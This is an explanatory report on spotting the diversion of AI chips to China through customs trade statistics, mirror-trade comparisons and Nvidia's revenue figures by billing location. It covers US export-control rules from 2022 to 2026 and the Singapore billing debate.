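# Detecting AI chip diversion with trade statistics and open-source intelligence

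## AI chip export controls and the records that chip sales create

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many simultaneous multiplications needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the strongest of these chips to China. For most of that time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement still applies when a chip is resold or re-exported from another country. A Malaysian company that buys a Taiwanese-built server containing these chips needs BIS's permission to send it to Shenzhen, even if the server has never been in the United States.

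AI chips have reached China despite US export controls, and US prosecutors have brought cases over some of them. Journalists, think tanks and commercial data firms look for evidence of other shipments in records that anyone can read or buy, such as customs statistics, company accounts, Chinese procurement notices and research papers. Nearly all of these records exist for other purposes, such as collecting duty or winning a contract, which limits what they can prove.

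### Diversion and the lawful business that resembles it

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a buyer, place or use that the export rules forbid. For example, a server used only in Kuala Lumpur has still been diverted if a company with a Chinese parent obtained it there without a licence.

Much lawful trade looks like chip diversion because it also involves transshipment, in which a seller sends goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. A server that travels from Taiwan through Singapore to a data centre in Jakarta leaves much the same trail as one bound for China. Trade statistics can also mislead analysts by listing Hong Kong separately from China. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping a controlled chip there without a licence already violates the export rules.

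Resale inside China is harder to classify. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells an H100 (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) to a local university commits no crime under Chinese law. The dealer may well be breaking US rules, which cover what BIS calls in-country transfers, but US regulators have little power over two parties in Shenzhen. For anyone looking for diversion, the sale is mostly useful as evidence that somebody brought the chip into China, though it does not show who did so or when.

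A Chinese company can also rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, without any chip moving. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power this way, and it repeated the view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export controls therefore did not bar such rentals until BIS restricted the large ones in November 2026. The status of older deals is not fully settled. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about them in the new rule.

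### Which chips and buyers the rules covered, and when

BIS measures chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Its predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of about 5,000.

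BIS (2022) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, and the part covering advanced chips took effect two weeks later. Nvidia had been under an individual order covering the A100 and H100 since August. The published rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the data links and sold the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) called this a "clever tweak". Selling the altered chips in China was lawful until BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023.

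The October 2023 rule applied well beyond China. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* quotes Nvidia's description of the added country groups, which included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Malaysia and Singapore remained outside those groups for another three years.

BIS can restrict a single company's exports by letter with immediate effect, so the date in a published rule is not always the date that applies. The 2023 rule was due to start on 17 November, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the rule covered its strongest data-centre chips from that day. The government also notified Nvidia directly about the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Nvidia (2025)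 gave 9 April 2025 as the day it learned that the H20 needed a licence for China, after it had sold $4.6 billion worth earlier in the quarter. Outsiders found out from the company's securities filings. The licence requirement stayed in place, but in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The first came in August and led to only about $60 million of sales.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The legal text, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is narrower than "H200 sales are allowed". BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, but only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample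 of the chips on US soil first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that a US tariff on chips of the same performance arrived in parallel. BIS still presumes refusal for shipments that set out for China from any other foreign country, which its regulations call reexports. So a lawfully licensed H200, though made in Taiwan, should reach China by way of the United States. One that arrives from Malaysia almost certainly has no licence behind it. (In trade statistics a re-export is something else: an export, from any country, of goods that were imported earlier and have changed little or not at all.)

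Official sales to China also seem to be small. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises a filing in which Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter.

On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified an existing licence requirement for supplying Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located. In January 2025 BIS moved most of that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme. This left unclear whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI firms had used units in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips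 without licences. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement had applied throughout, but it allows bona fide data-centre operators to keep using the items they already had.

The move between regulations changed the evidence needed to show a violation. Under the 2023 wording, an exporter broke the rule only if it knew where the buyer's headquarters were. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that liability is now strict for the strongest class of chips, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing the headquarters' location.

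The newest controls are in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS announced on 15 November and filed on 16 November, and which took effect on 19 November. The rule uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where older rules used "AI", which matters when searching the text. Two of its requirements bear on diversion. First, exporters need a licence when they know that chips will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Second, exporters need a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

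| In force | Chips or buyers newly affected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2022 | A100, H100 and chips of similar power to China | BIS |
| 23 October 2023 | A800, H800 and L40S to China, by direct notice to Nvidia | Export Compliance Daily |
| 17 November 2023 | Remaining chips under the 2023 rule, including the L40 and RTX 4090; more destination countries | HotHardware |
| 17 November 2023 | Companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China | BIS |
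| 9 April 2025 | H20 to China; government agreed in July 2025 to grant licences | Nvidia |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 and equivalents: case-by-case review for direct US exports to China, announced in December 2025 | BIS |
| 31 May 2026 | No new restriction; BIS confirmed the 2023 rule on overseas subsidiaries | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | Large-scale remote access by Chinese companies; licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | BIS |

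Two transition periods are still running. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster also describe a conditional 30-day allowance for goods that were already in transit.

Whether a shipment was legal depends on the rule in force on the day it moved. A 2026 photograph of a rack of A800s in Hangzhou would not prove a violation, because the owner may have bought them openly from Nvidia in the summer of 2023. The same is true of H20s, since Nvidia sold so many in China before April 2025. A B200, one of the Blackwell data-centre chips, would be stronger evidence, because it is far above every limit BIS has set and Nvidia has never been free to sell it to China.

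Whether a chip export to a third country needs a licence also depends on its date. In 2025 a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent could import H200s without a licence, so a surge in Malaysian imports that year is not in itself a sign of a violation. Any violation would have occurred when somebody sent the chips on.

### The path of one server

Most of these chips are shipped inside AI servers, computers that typically hold four to eight of them. In a hypothetical example, a Malaysian cloud company orders a server with eight H200s in the summer of 2025.

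TSMC fabricates the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells them to a server maker, which builds the machine there too. A few large companies keep the detailed paperwork from this stage, and outsiders see only totals. Nvidia's accounts have broken revenue down by billing location, the country to which the seller sends the invoice, which can differ from the country where the goods go. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's statement that products billed to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Those billings came to $10.1 billion in a single quarter.

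The server then crosses its first border, on its way to a distributor in Malaysia. Taiwanese customs hold an export declaration, Malaysian customs hold an import declaration, and the airline holds an air waybill. An air waybill is the air-freight counterpart of a bill of lading, the carrier's document naming the shipper, receiver and goods for one shipment. The public sees a monthly total for an HS code, the number customs authorities use to classify a good, and that total combines this server with other computers.

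US officials have only a limited advantage here. Exporters report shipments from the United States through the Automated Export System, but this server went from Taiwan to Malaysia. BIS received no licence application either, because the sale did not need a licence in 2025. Under the November 2026 rule, the same sale produces a licence application, or an exporter's report if the buyer is American. The date of a sale therefore determines both which records exist and whether the sale was lawful.

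The distributor sells the server to a reseller, which sells it to the cloud company. These sales produce invoices and perhaps a signed statement about the end user, all kept in private files. If the buyer is a front company, which buys for someone whose identity or purpose it hides, these records can be complete and consistent but still false. A company registry may list the front company's directors and shareholders but may not reveal its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

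If the server goes into a Malaysian data centre, the building has a permit and a power connection, and someone can visit it. But anyone who sends it on to Shenzhen has good reason to misdescribe it at the border, and the next accurate record may come from the Chinese end user.

| Hand-over | Record | Holder | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC to Nvidia | Orders, delivery notes | Both companies | Totals in company accounts |
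| Nvidia to server maker | Invoice with billing location, serial numbers | Both companies | Nvidia's revenue by country |
| Server maker to distributor | Export and import declarations | Customs in each country | Monthly totals by HS code |
| Same journey | Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier, customs | Single shipments, where data firms can buy the records |
| Distributor to reseller | Invoice, end-user statement | The two companies | Usually nothing; registries describe the companies |
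| Reseller to data centre | Delivery and warranty papers, building permit, power contract | Reseller, operator, local authorities | Some permits, announcements, satellite images |
| Onward to China | Re-export declaration, possibly false | Customs, freight agent | Monthly totals, if the sender declared the goods correctly |
| Arrival at a Chinese user | Tender and award notices, online listings, research papers | Buyer, dealer, researchers | Often the document itself |

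Outsiders can see some of what happens at both ends of this path but very little in the middle, where the diversion happens. Most open-source work has to infer the middle from evidence at the ends. Attempts to trace it for one company, such as the Singapore-based cloud firm Megaspeed, require combining several kinds of records.

### Four levels of proof

Findings from these records fall into four levels, from weakest to strongest: that someone wanted the chip, that someone offered it, that someone in China has it, and that someone moved it there unlawfully.

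A tender notice, in which a public body describes what it wants to buy, reaches the first level. A Chinese university that asks for eight H100s has shown demand for them, but it may never receive them or may accept a Chinese substitute.

A dealer's listing or a supplier's bid shows only that someone offered chips for sale. Offers are easy to make, and a dealer can advertise stock that somebody else holds or that nobody holds. An award notice, which names the supplier that a public body has agreed to buy from, is stronger evidence because both parties have committed themselves, but it comes before delivery and so doesn't show that the chips arrived.

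Proving possession requires direct evidence of the hardware, such as an acceptance record or a photograph of the installed server with a legible serial number. A research paper that reports training on H100s is often not enough, since the researchers may have rented the chips abroad. Proof of possession also doesn't establish the total quantity. A photograph of one server is evidence of eight chips, even if the caption claims there are many more.

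Unlawful movement is much harder to show. An investigator needs to know the model of chip, the date it moved, and the route or the people who moved it, and needs grounds for believing that no licence covered the shipment. If the rule depends on knowledge, as the new one on remote access does, the investigator also needs evidence of what the exporter knew. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders have to infer that none existed. That inference is close to safe for a B200 in Shenzhen, but for an H20 it requires a shipping date after 9 April 2025 and some reason to rule out the licensed sales, neither of which can be established from a photograph of the rack.

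## Comparing customs statistics between countries

Customs services publish monthly totals of the goods that cross their borders, sorted by product and partner country. People looking for diverted AI chips often start with these totals because they are free, cover whole countries and come out quickly. The totals can show a sudden rise in trade on a route, but not whether anyone using it broke a rule.

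An analyst first chooses the HS codes that cover the goods, then chooses which countries' reports to use, works out what trade normally looked like, and searches for breaks from that baseline. In the last step, called mirror-trade analysis, the analyst compares what the exporting country reported with what the importing country reported.

### Codes for servers, cards and bare chips

Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). They travel inside servers, on cards that fit into servers, or as bare chips, and each form has its own HS code.

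| Form | Usual HS code | Ordinary goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| AI server or rack | 8471.50, processing units | Servers for websites, email and databases |
| GPU card | 8473.30, computer parts | Gaming cards, memory modules, motherboards |
| Bare GPU | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

Analysts can start with Nvidia's *Export Regulations*, a web page that lists the HS code the company applies to each product. Other exporters may classify a similar machine differently. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) is a ruling on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs each. It cites 8471.50 but also mentions 8471.41 and 8471.49, which cover complete computers and computer systems. Another code, 8471.80, covers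 computer units that fit nowhere else. An analyst who follows only one of these codes could mistake a change in classification for a change in trade, so it helps to check their total as well.

None of the codes separates controlled goods from ordinary ones. The US government had to work around this when it put a tariff on advanced AI chips in January 2026. As Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* explains, the tariff applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 only if they also meet performance specifications. Public trade statistics don't include those specifications.

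They often do include quantities, which allow a rough separation by price. Dividing a month's value by the number of items, or by their weight, gives a unit value. Suppose that ordinary servers cost $8,000 and AI servers $300,000, and that the average server on some route costs $50,000. The AI share of the machines is then

(50,000 − 8,000) / (300,000 − 8,000) ≈ 14%.

The AI servers make up 14% of the machines but about 86% of the total value, so a jump in the average price can reveal them even when the number of machines hardly changes.

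The estimate depends on the assumed prices and on what counts as one item. An exporter might declare a GB300 rack as one machine or as 18, which would change the average price by a factor of 18. Price per kilogram is less sensitive to how items are counted. The United States has a more precise export line for bare chips. Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40* shows that this line covers only GPUs and counts them by number. But countries share only the first six digits of a code, so the importing country may have no matching line. The US figures also miss everything shipped directly from Taiwan.

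### Reporting countries, baselines and breaks

A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China could appear in four sets of figures: Taiwan's exports, Malaysia's imports, Malaysia's exports and China's imports. The main international database, UN Comtrade, has no entry for Taiwan and puts its trade under "Other Asia". This matters little, because almost all the exports under that label are Taiwan's. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) used Taiwan's own customs figures and found that they made up 98.9% of the total. Countries also report at different speeds, which makes comparison harder. In the same dataset, Taiwan's series ran to June 2024 but Singapore's stopped in March.

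The baseline should cover at least a year, because server orders are irregular and one data centre can dominate a month. Coalition for Prosperous America's *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, a study by an advocacy group that tracks Chinese goods avoiding US tariffs, uses a three-year average. For AI servers, a baseline that long includes a time when the product barely existed, so almost any later month looks extraordinary. Comparing the route with the exporter's sales to the rest of the world is also useful. Taiwan's exports of computing products, including servers, almost doubled in the first two months of 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2026). If its shipments to one country also doubled in those months, they were only keeping pace with its overall exports of these products.

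Breaks from the baseline are most interesting when they fall close to a change in the export rules, but lawful buyers also stock up before a deadline and look for new suppliers after one. *The Great Transshipment Scam* (White House, 2026), a review of estimates, discusses a similar pattern involving Chinese goods and US tariffs. Imports from the suspected transit countries rose as direct imports from China fell, but the review accepts that part of the shift came from real changes in production and investment.

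The next step is to check whether the goods were re-exported. The Coalition for a Prosperous America looks for six-digit codes in which direct trade falls while trade into a third country and from there to the final market rises. It caps its estimate at the smaller of the flows into and out of the third country. For example, if Malaysia's server imports run $1.5 billion above their baseline and its declared server exports to China and Hong Kong rise by $60 million, at most $60 million of the increase was openly re-exported to those two markets. The rest stayed in Malaysia, went elsewhere, or left under a false description. The coalition describes its results as upper bounds and as a tool for choosing what to investigate.

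This kind of comparison gives clearer answers when the third country has little use for the goods. Brookings' *China’s transshipment of goods to the US* reports that German exports to several countries rose after Western governments restricted trade with Russia, and that demand in those countries did not explain the rise. Malaysia is a harder case because it is building many data centres.

### The mirror gap and its corrections

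For trade from country A to country B, the mirror gap is

gap = imports that B reports from A − exports that A reports to B.

Economists developed the comparison to study tax evasion. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The shortfall in reported imports was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, and each extra percentage point of tax was associated with roughly 3% more evasion. The shortfall was also larger when a closely related product had a lower tax, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as the lower-taxed product.

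Chip diversion should often produce the opposite gap in trade statistics from tariff evasion. An importer who evades tariffs hides goods on arrival, so reported imports fall below reported exports. With chips, the exporter has the most reason to hide the shipment, since US rules forbid the sale and Chinese law does not forbid the purchase. If the exporter conceals the shipment and the Chinese buyer declares it honestly, China will report imports that no other country reports as exports.

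These extra imports may not appear where an analyst first looks, because countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a Taiwanese-built server reaches Shenzhen through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. The discrepancy therefore appears between Taiwan and China, even though they did not trade directly with each other. A lawful resale would produce the same discrepancy.

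Other differences come purely from accounting. Export figures usually value goods at the exporter's border, while import figures add freight and insurance. *Is the US-China trade war spoiling international trade statistics?* (Stan, Linsi and Mügge) cites an OECD estimate that freight and insurance add an average of 6.5% in trade between the United States and China. The percentage is probably lower for AI servers, because they are worth so much per kilogram. Goods that leave in March and arrive in April also appear under different months in the two countries' statistics.

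Suppose Taiwan reports $500 million of server exports to Malaysia in the first quarter, and Malaysia reports $525 million of server imports from Taiwan. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Correction | Malaysia's imports | Taiwan's exports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 525 | 500 | +25 |
| Take 4% off imports for freight and insurance | 504 | 500 | +4 |
| Add 16 that left in March and arrived in April; remove 10 that left in December | 510 | 500 | +10 |
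| Remove 40 of Taiwanese-made servers bought through Singapore | 470 | 500 | −30 |
| Remove 10 of US-made servers that Taiwan re-exported | 470 | 490 | −20 |

These corrections turn a surplus of $25 million into a shortfall of $20 million. Some servers may have changed planes in Malaysia without clearing customs there, which would be worth investigating. But if freight and insurance came to 2% instead of 4%, the shortfall would shrink to $9.5 million, and analysts rarely know any of these corrections exactly.

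Real gaps also change for reasons that nobody fully understands. Peters calculates in *China’s Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* that from 2010 to 2019 the United States recorded, on average, about 14% more imports from China than China recorded as exports. From 2020 it recorded about 3.5% less. Tariffs may be one cause, since importers who understate their purchases pay less duty. Peters also lists pandemic logistics, relocated factories and ordinary drift in measurement, and notes that these explanations cannot be separated using mirror data. Stan and colleagues found that American importers appeared to under-report 43.4% of the products with new tariffs, but also 36.5% of those without. With that much noise, a gap of a few per cent in server trade means little, but a sudden change in a gap that had been stable for years is more informative.

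Hong Kong also makes the comparison harder, because so much of its trade is in goods bound for other places. A Taiwanese firm may declare a server as an export to Hong Kong, and its buyer in Shenzhen may later declare it as an import from Taiwan. Taiwan then seems to have exported too much to Hong Kong and too little to China, even though neither firm misreported the trade. Adding Hong Kong's imports to the mainland's would count the server twice. Peters leaves Hong Kong out, while Stan and colleagues combine it with China. For chips, combining them makes more sense because BIS treats them as one destination, but the analyst has to subtract the trade between the two.

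### What economists have measured

Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre conducted the most complete statistical study of the US chip controls. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled products to China, before and after each rule. They estimate that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by about 21%, though this result barely meets the loosest threshold commonly used for statistical significance. Chip exports to China from the other producing economies showed no significant change on average, but their exports of chip-making equipment to China rose by 66%.

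Bonnet and colleagues also looked for rerouting through ASEAN, the ten-country Southeast Asian bloc that includes Malaysia and Singapore. US chip exports to the bloc did not rise significantly, so they found no clear sign of rerouting in the totals.

The study is weaker evidence against AI chip diversion than it appears. Its 32 product codes include bare chips under 8542.31 but leave out headings 8471 and 8473, where AI servers and GPU cards belong. A billion dollars' worth of AI servers flown from Taiwan to Malaysia would therefore not have changed the result. The data also end in August 2024 at the latest.

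Aggregate statistics can also overstate rerouting. *Trade Rerouting during the US–China Trade War* (Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, 2025) used records of individual transactions to study Chinese goods reaching the United States through Vietnam. According to a UC San Diego brief, the stricter test required the same firm to import a product from China and export the same product to the United States within the same quarter. The looser test matched products but not firms. According to the researchers' summary for VoxChina, 16.5% of Vietnam's exports to the United States appeared to be rerouted under the looser test, but only 1.7% did under the stricter one.

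Most of the difference comes from pairs of unrelated companies, such as one that imports Chinese routers for local offices and another that exports routers it assembled itself. Monthly totals for Malaysia allow only the looser test, so a match between its server imports and exports could also come from unrelated companies.

### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

In spring 2025, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia drew wide attention as possible evidence of chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* put them at $3.4 million in March 2023, $401.9 million in March 2024 and $1,873.9 million in March 2025. Its follow-up, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, gave $2.74 billion for April. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gave a total of $4.877 billion for 2024, an average of $406 million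 a month, which is a better baseline than any single month.

| Month | Reported value, $ million | Multiple of the average month in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| March 2024 | 401.9 | 1.0 |
| January 2025 | 1,120 | 2.8 |
| February 2025 | 627 | 1.5 |
| March 2025 | 1,873.9 | 4.6 |
| April 2025 | 2,740 | 6.7 |

Tom's Hardware calculated that Taiwan's exports had risen by 55,117% between March 2023 and March 2025. The figure is correct, but it is so large mostly because Taiwan shipped so little in March 2023. Another $6.6 million of exports that month would have raised the base to $10 million and cut the increase to about 18,600%, though the increase in dollars would still have been almost $1.9 billion.

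Percentage growth also obscures when most of the increase occurred. Exports grew 118-fold between March 2023 and March 2024 and less than fivefold in the following year, but the second year accounted for about four fifths of the dollar increase over the two years.

A rise to almost seven times the previous year's average still needs an explanation. Lennart Heim, the AI policy researcher whose post prompted the first article, suggested two possibilities, neither of which would require anything illegal. Buyers might have been hurrying to import the goods before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, or companies might have been processing them in Malaysia before shipping them elsewhere.

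It is uncertain which products the figures cover. Tom's Hardware described them as everything under heading 8471, from cheap laptops to AI servers, and said that Taiwan's public database did not allow a more specific search. Heim's post refers to 8471.80, the code for miscellaneous computer units. Laptops have a separate code, so they could not explain a rise in 8471.80. The March 2023 figure seems more likely to cover only 8471.80, since $3.4 million would be very little for all the computers Taiwan sold to Malaysia in a month.

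The reports also disagree about the same months. The follow-up article gave $1.96 billion for March 2025 and called it a 3,400% increase on March 2023, which implies a base of about $56 million instead of $3.4 million. Both figures are higher than in the first article, as they would be if the second series covered a broader set of codes. TrendForce's figures don't fit that explanation, because they are higher for March 2025, at $2.4 billion, but lower for March 2024, at $161 million. Anyone using the series should download it again from the Taiwanese database and record the code.

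In successive headlines, "computer systems" became "chips", then "GPUs", and finally "NVIDIA GPUs". The text of the first article warns that the customs codes cannot distinguish AI servers from laptops, but the second treats the whole amount as GPUs. TrendForce repeats the warning, but its headline does not reflect it. The April reports do not confirm one another, because they all go back to a single post on X by the user @kakashiii111.

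TrendForce also relayed a calculation that Malaysia's imports from February to April 2025 equalled 13% of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter. The comparison is unreliable even if every machine was an AI server, because a server's price includes memory, other companies' processors and the server maker's profit, none of which is Nvidia's revenue.

The published series stops in April 2025, and the totals available for 2026 are too broad to extend it. October 2026 is the latest month for which both countries have reported. Taiwan's worldwide exports reached a record $96.76 billion that month, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026) reports that Malaysia's imports of all goods rose 54.4% from a year earlier, also to a record. Servers are clearly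 a large part of Taiwan's boom. *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts data-processing machines at 33.5% of Taiwan's exports from January to August, or about $192 billion.

Malaysia's imports of capital goods were 18.3% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, according to DOSM, the national statistics office. Capital goods include aircraft and factory machinery as well as servers, so server shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia could have risen or fallen since April 2025.

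The next break in the series will also be hard to interpret. December 2026 is the first full month in which most buyers in Malaysia need a US licence for advanced AI chips. Shipments could drop sharply while applications are pending, even if no earlier buyer diverted chips.

### Chips that the totals hide

A monthly total under 8471.50 does not distinguish a server full of H20s from one full of B200s, although export rules have treated these chips very differently. It does not identify the buyer either, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary looks the same as a sale to a Malaysian bank.

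Small diversions cannot be detected in monthly trade totals. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of what Taiwan reportedly sent to Malaysia in March 2025 alone.

Much larger amounts may have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with as much computing capacity as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The estimate is based on indictments and press investigations, not on customs totals.

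Customs totals are also only as accurate as the declarations behind them. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwanese authorities detained three people on suspicion of buying AI servers in Taiwan and exporting them with fraudulent documents. An exporter might declare a $300,000 AI server as a $2,000 desktop computer bound for Japan, then send it to China. Taiwan's statistics would record a $2,000 desktop exported to Japan. If the Chinese buyer smuggled the server in without declaring it, the only discrepancy between the countries' statistics would be that Japan's recorded imports from Taiwan were $2,000 lower than Taiwan's recorded exports to Japan.

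## Comparing where chips are billed and where they are shipped

A chipmaker's accounts cover the same trade from the seller's side and don't depend on what an exporter tells customs. Companies listed in the United States must report revenue from each country where they earn a material amount and disclose how they assigned sales to countries. But they can choose the method, and that choice can move billions of dollars in reported revenue from one country to another.

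A chipmaker can assign a sale to the country where the customer receives the invoice, where the goods are delivered, or where the customer has its headquarters. Three hypothetical sales show how this choice can change the country recorded.

| Sale | By billing location | By delivery address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's Singapore office buys chips and has them sent to a server factory in Taiwan | Singapore | Taiwan | United States |
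| A Chinese internet company's Singapore subsidiary buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia | Singapore | Malaysia | China |
| A Taiwanese server maker buys chips, builds a server in Taiwan and sells it to a Malaysian reseller | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |

Only the headquarters method puts the Chinese company's purchase under China. No method puts the reseller's purchase under Malaysia, because the chipmaker's customer was the server maker.

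### Singapore in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia reported revenue by billing location until the middle of fiscal 2026 and has reported it by customer headquarters since then. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is mostly calendar 2024. Its fiscal 2025 annual report gives three years of billing figures, and Nvidia (2026) gives the headquarters figures.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue, $ million | Billed to Singapore, $ million | Share | Delivered to Singapore |
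|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26,974 | 2,288 | 8.5% | No figure |
| 2024 | 60,922 | 6,831 | 11.2% | No figure |
| 2025 | 130,497 | 23,684 | 18.1% | Under 2% of revenue |
| 2026 | 215,938 | No longer reported | – | No figure |

Nvidia originally included its fiscal 2024 revenue from Singapore in a total for "other countries", and listed it separately in the annual accounts a year later.

For fiscal 2025, deliveries of under 2% mean that Nvidia shipped less than $2.6 billion of products to Singapore. Subtracting that from the billings gives

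23.7 − 2.6 = $21.1 billion.

Customers with a billing address in Singapore therefore had at least $21.1 billion of products delivered somewhere else. The amount could be as high as $23.7 billion, because some goods delivered in Singapore may have been billed in another country.

This difference measures only how often the invoice and the goods went to different countries, though it is sometimes read as an estimate of diversion. An office in Singapore that has chips sent to a factory in Taiwan adds to the difference, as would one that has servers sent to Shenzhen, and the accounts don't give the destination in either case.

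### How the figure became a suspicion

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue first attracted attention in late 2023. NBC Washington's *One tiny country drove 15% of Nvidia's revenue* reported that $2.7 billion had come from Singapore in the quarter to October, and quoted analysts who attributed this to the country's many data centres. Tech Wire Asia put spending per person at $600 in Singapore and about $3 in China, although dividing $2.7 billion by Singapore's roughly six million residents gives about $450. Tech Wire Asia also quoted a warning that the billing location was "not necessarily the point of consumption". Nvidia's later delivery figure makes the data-centre explanation doubtful, although it leaves out servers that other companies built and sent to Singapore.

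In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model, people asked where its chips had come from. Heijmans (2025) reported that Washington was looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore. Singapore's share of Nvidia's quarterly revenue had by then reached 22%, and people began to see it as a possible sign of diversion because it was so large for a small country. The share contained no information about DeepSeek or any other buyer, so it could not show whether chips were being passed on.

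According to The Star (2025), Singapore's trade ministry first responded by repeating Nvidia's statement that there was "no reason to believe" DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry also said it expected Nvidia to follow US export controls and Singapore's laws.

The Ministry of Trade and Industry gave a fuller answer in parliament on 18 February. In *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), it said that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. It said that these products went mainly to major enterprises and the Singapore government, and that the rest of the revenue billed in Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

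*Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), also from the trade ministry, records an exchange with Jamus Lim, an opposition member. Lim accepted that the billing could be legitimate accounting, but argued that so large an imbalance would invite action from abroad. Tan replied that global companies commonly centralise billing for goods and services in their regional hubs, whatever the delivery address. He compared the 22% billed to Singapore in one quarter with the less than 1% shipped there.

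The quarter was August to October 2024, when Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion. Customers in Singapore were therefore billed about $7.7 billion, while less than $351 million worth of Nvidia's products entered the country. The ministry's 1% and Nvidia's 2% are compatible because the ministry's figure covers a quarter, Nvidia's covers a full year, and both are upper limits.

Outsiders could check some of this answer at the time. The 22% came from Nvidia's published accounts, in which the company had also said for several quarters that most products billed to Singapore went elsewhere. Tan based the ministry's figure for deliveries on "our checks and the data that we have on hand", but the reply did not include the data. Singapore's import statistics allowed a rough test of that figure, limited by product codes that mix different goods. The claim about multinationals was harder to test because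 neither Nvidia nor the ministry published a list of the customers or destinations.

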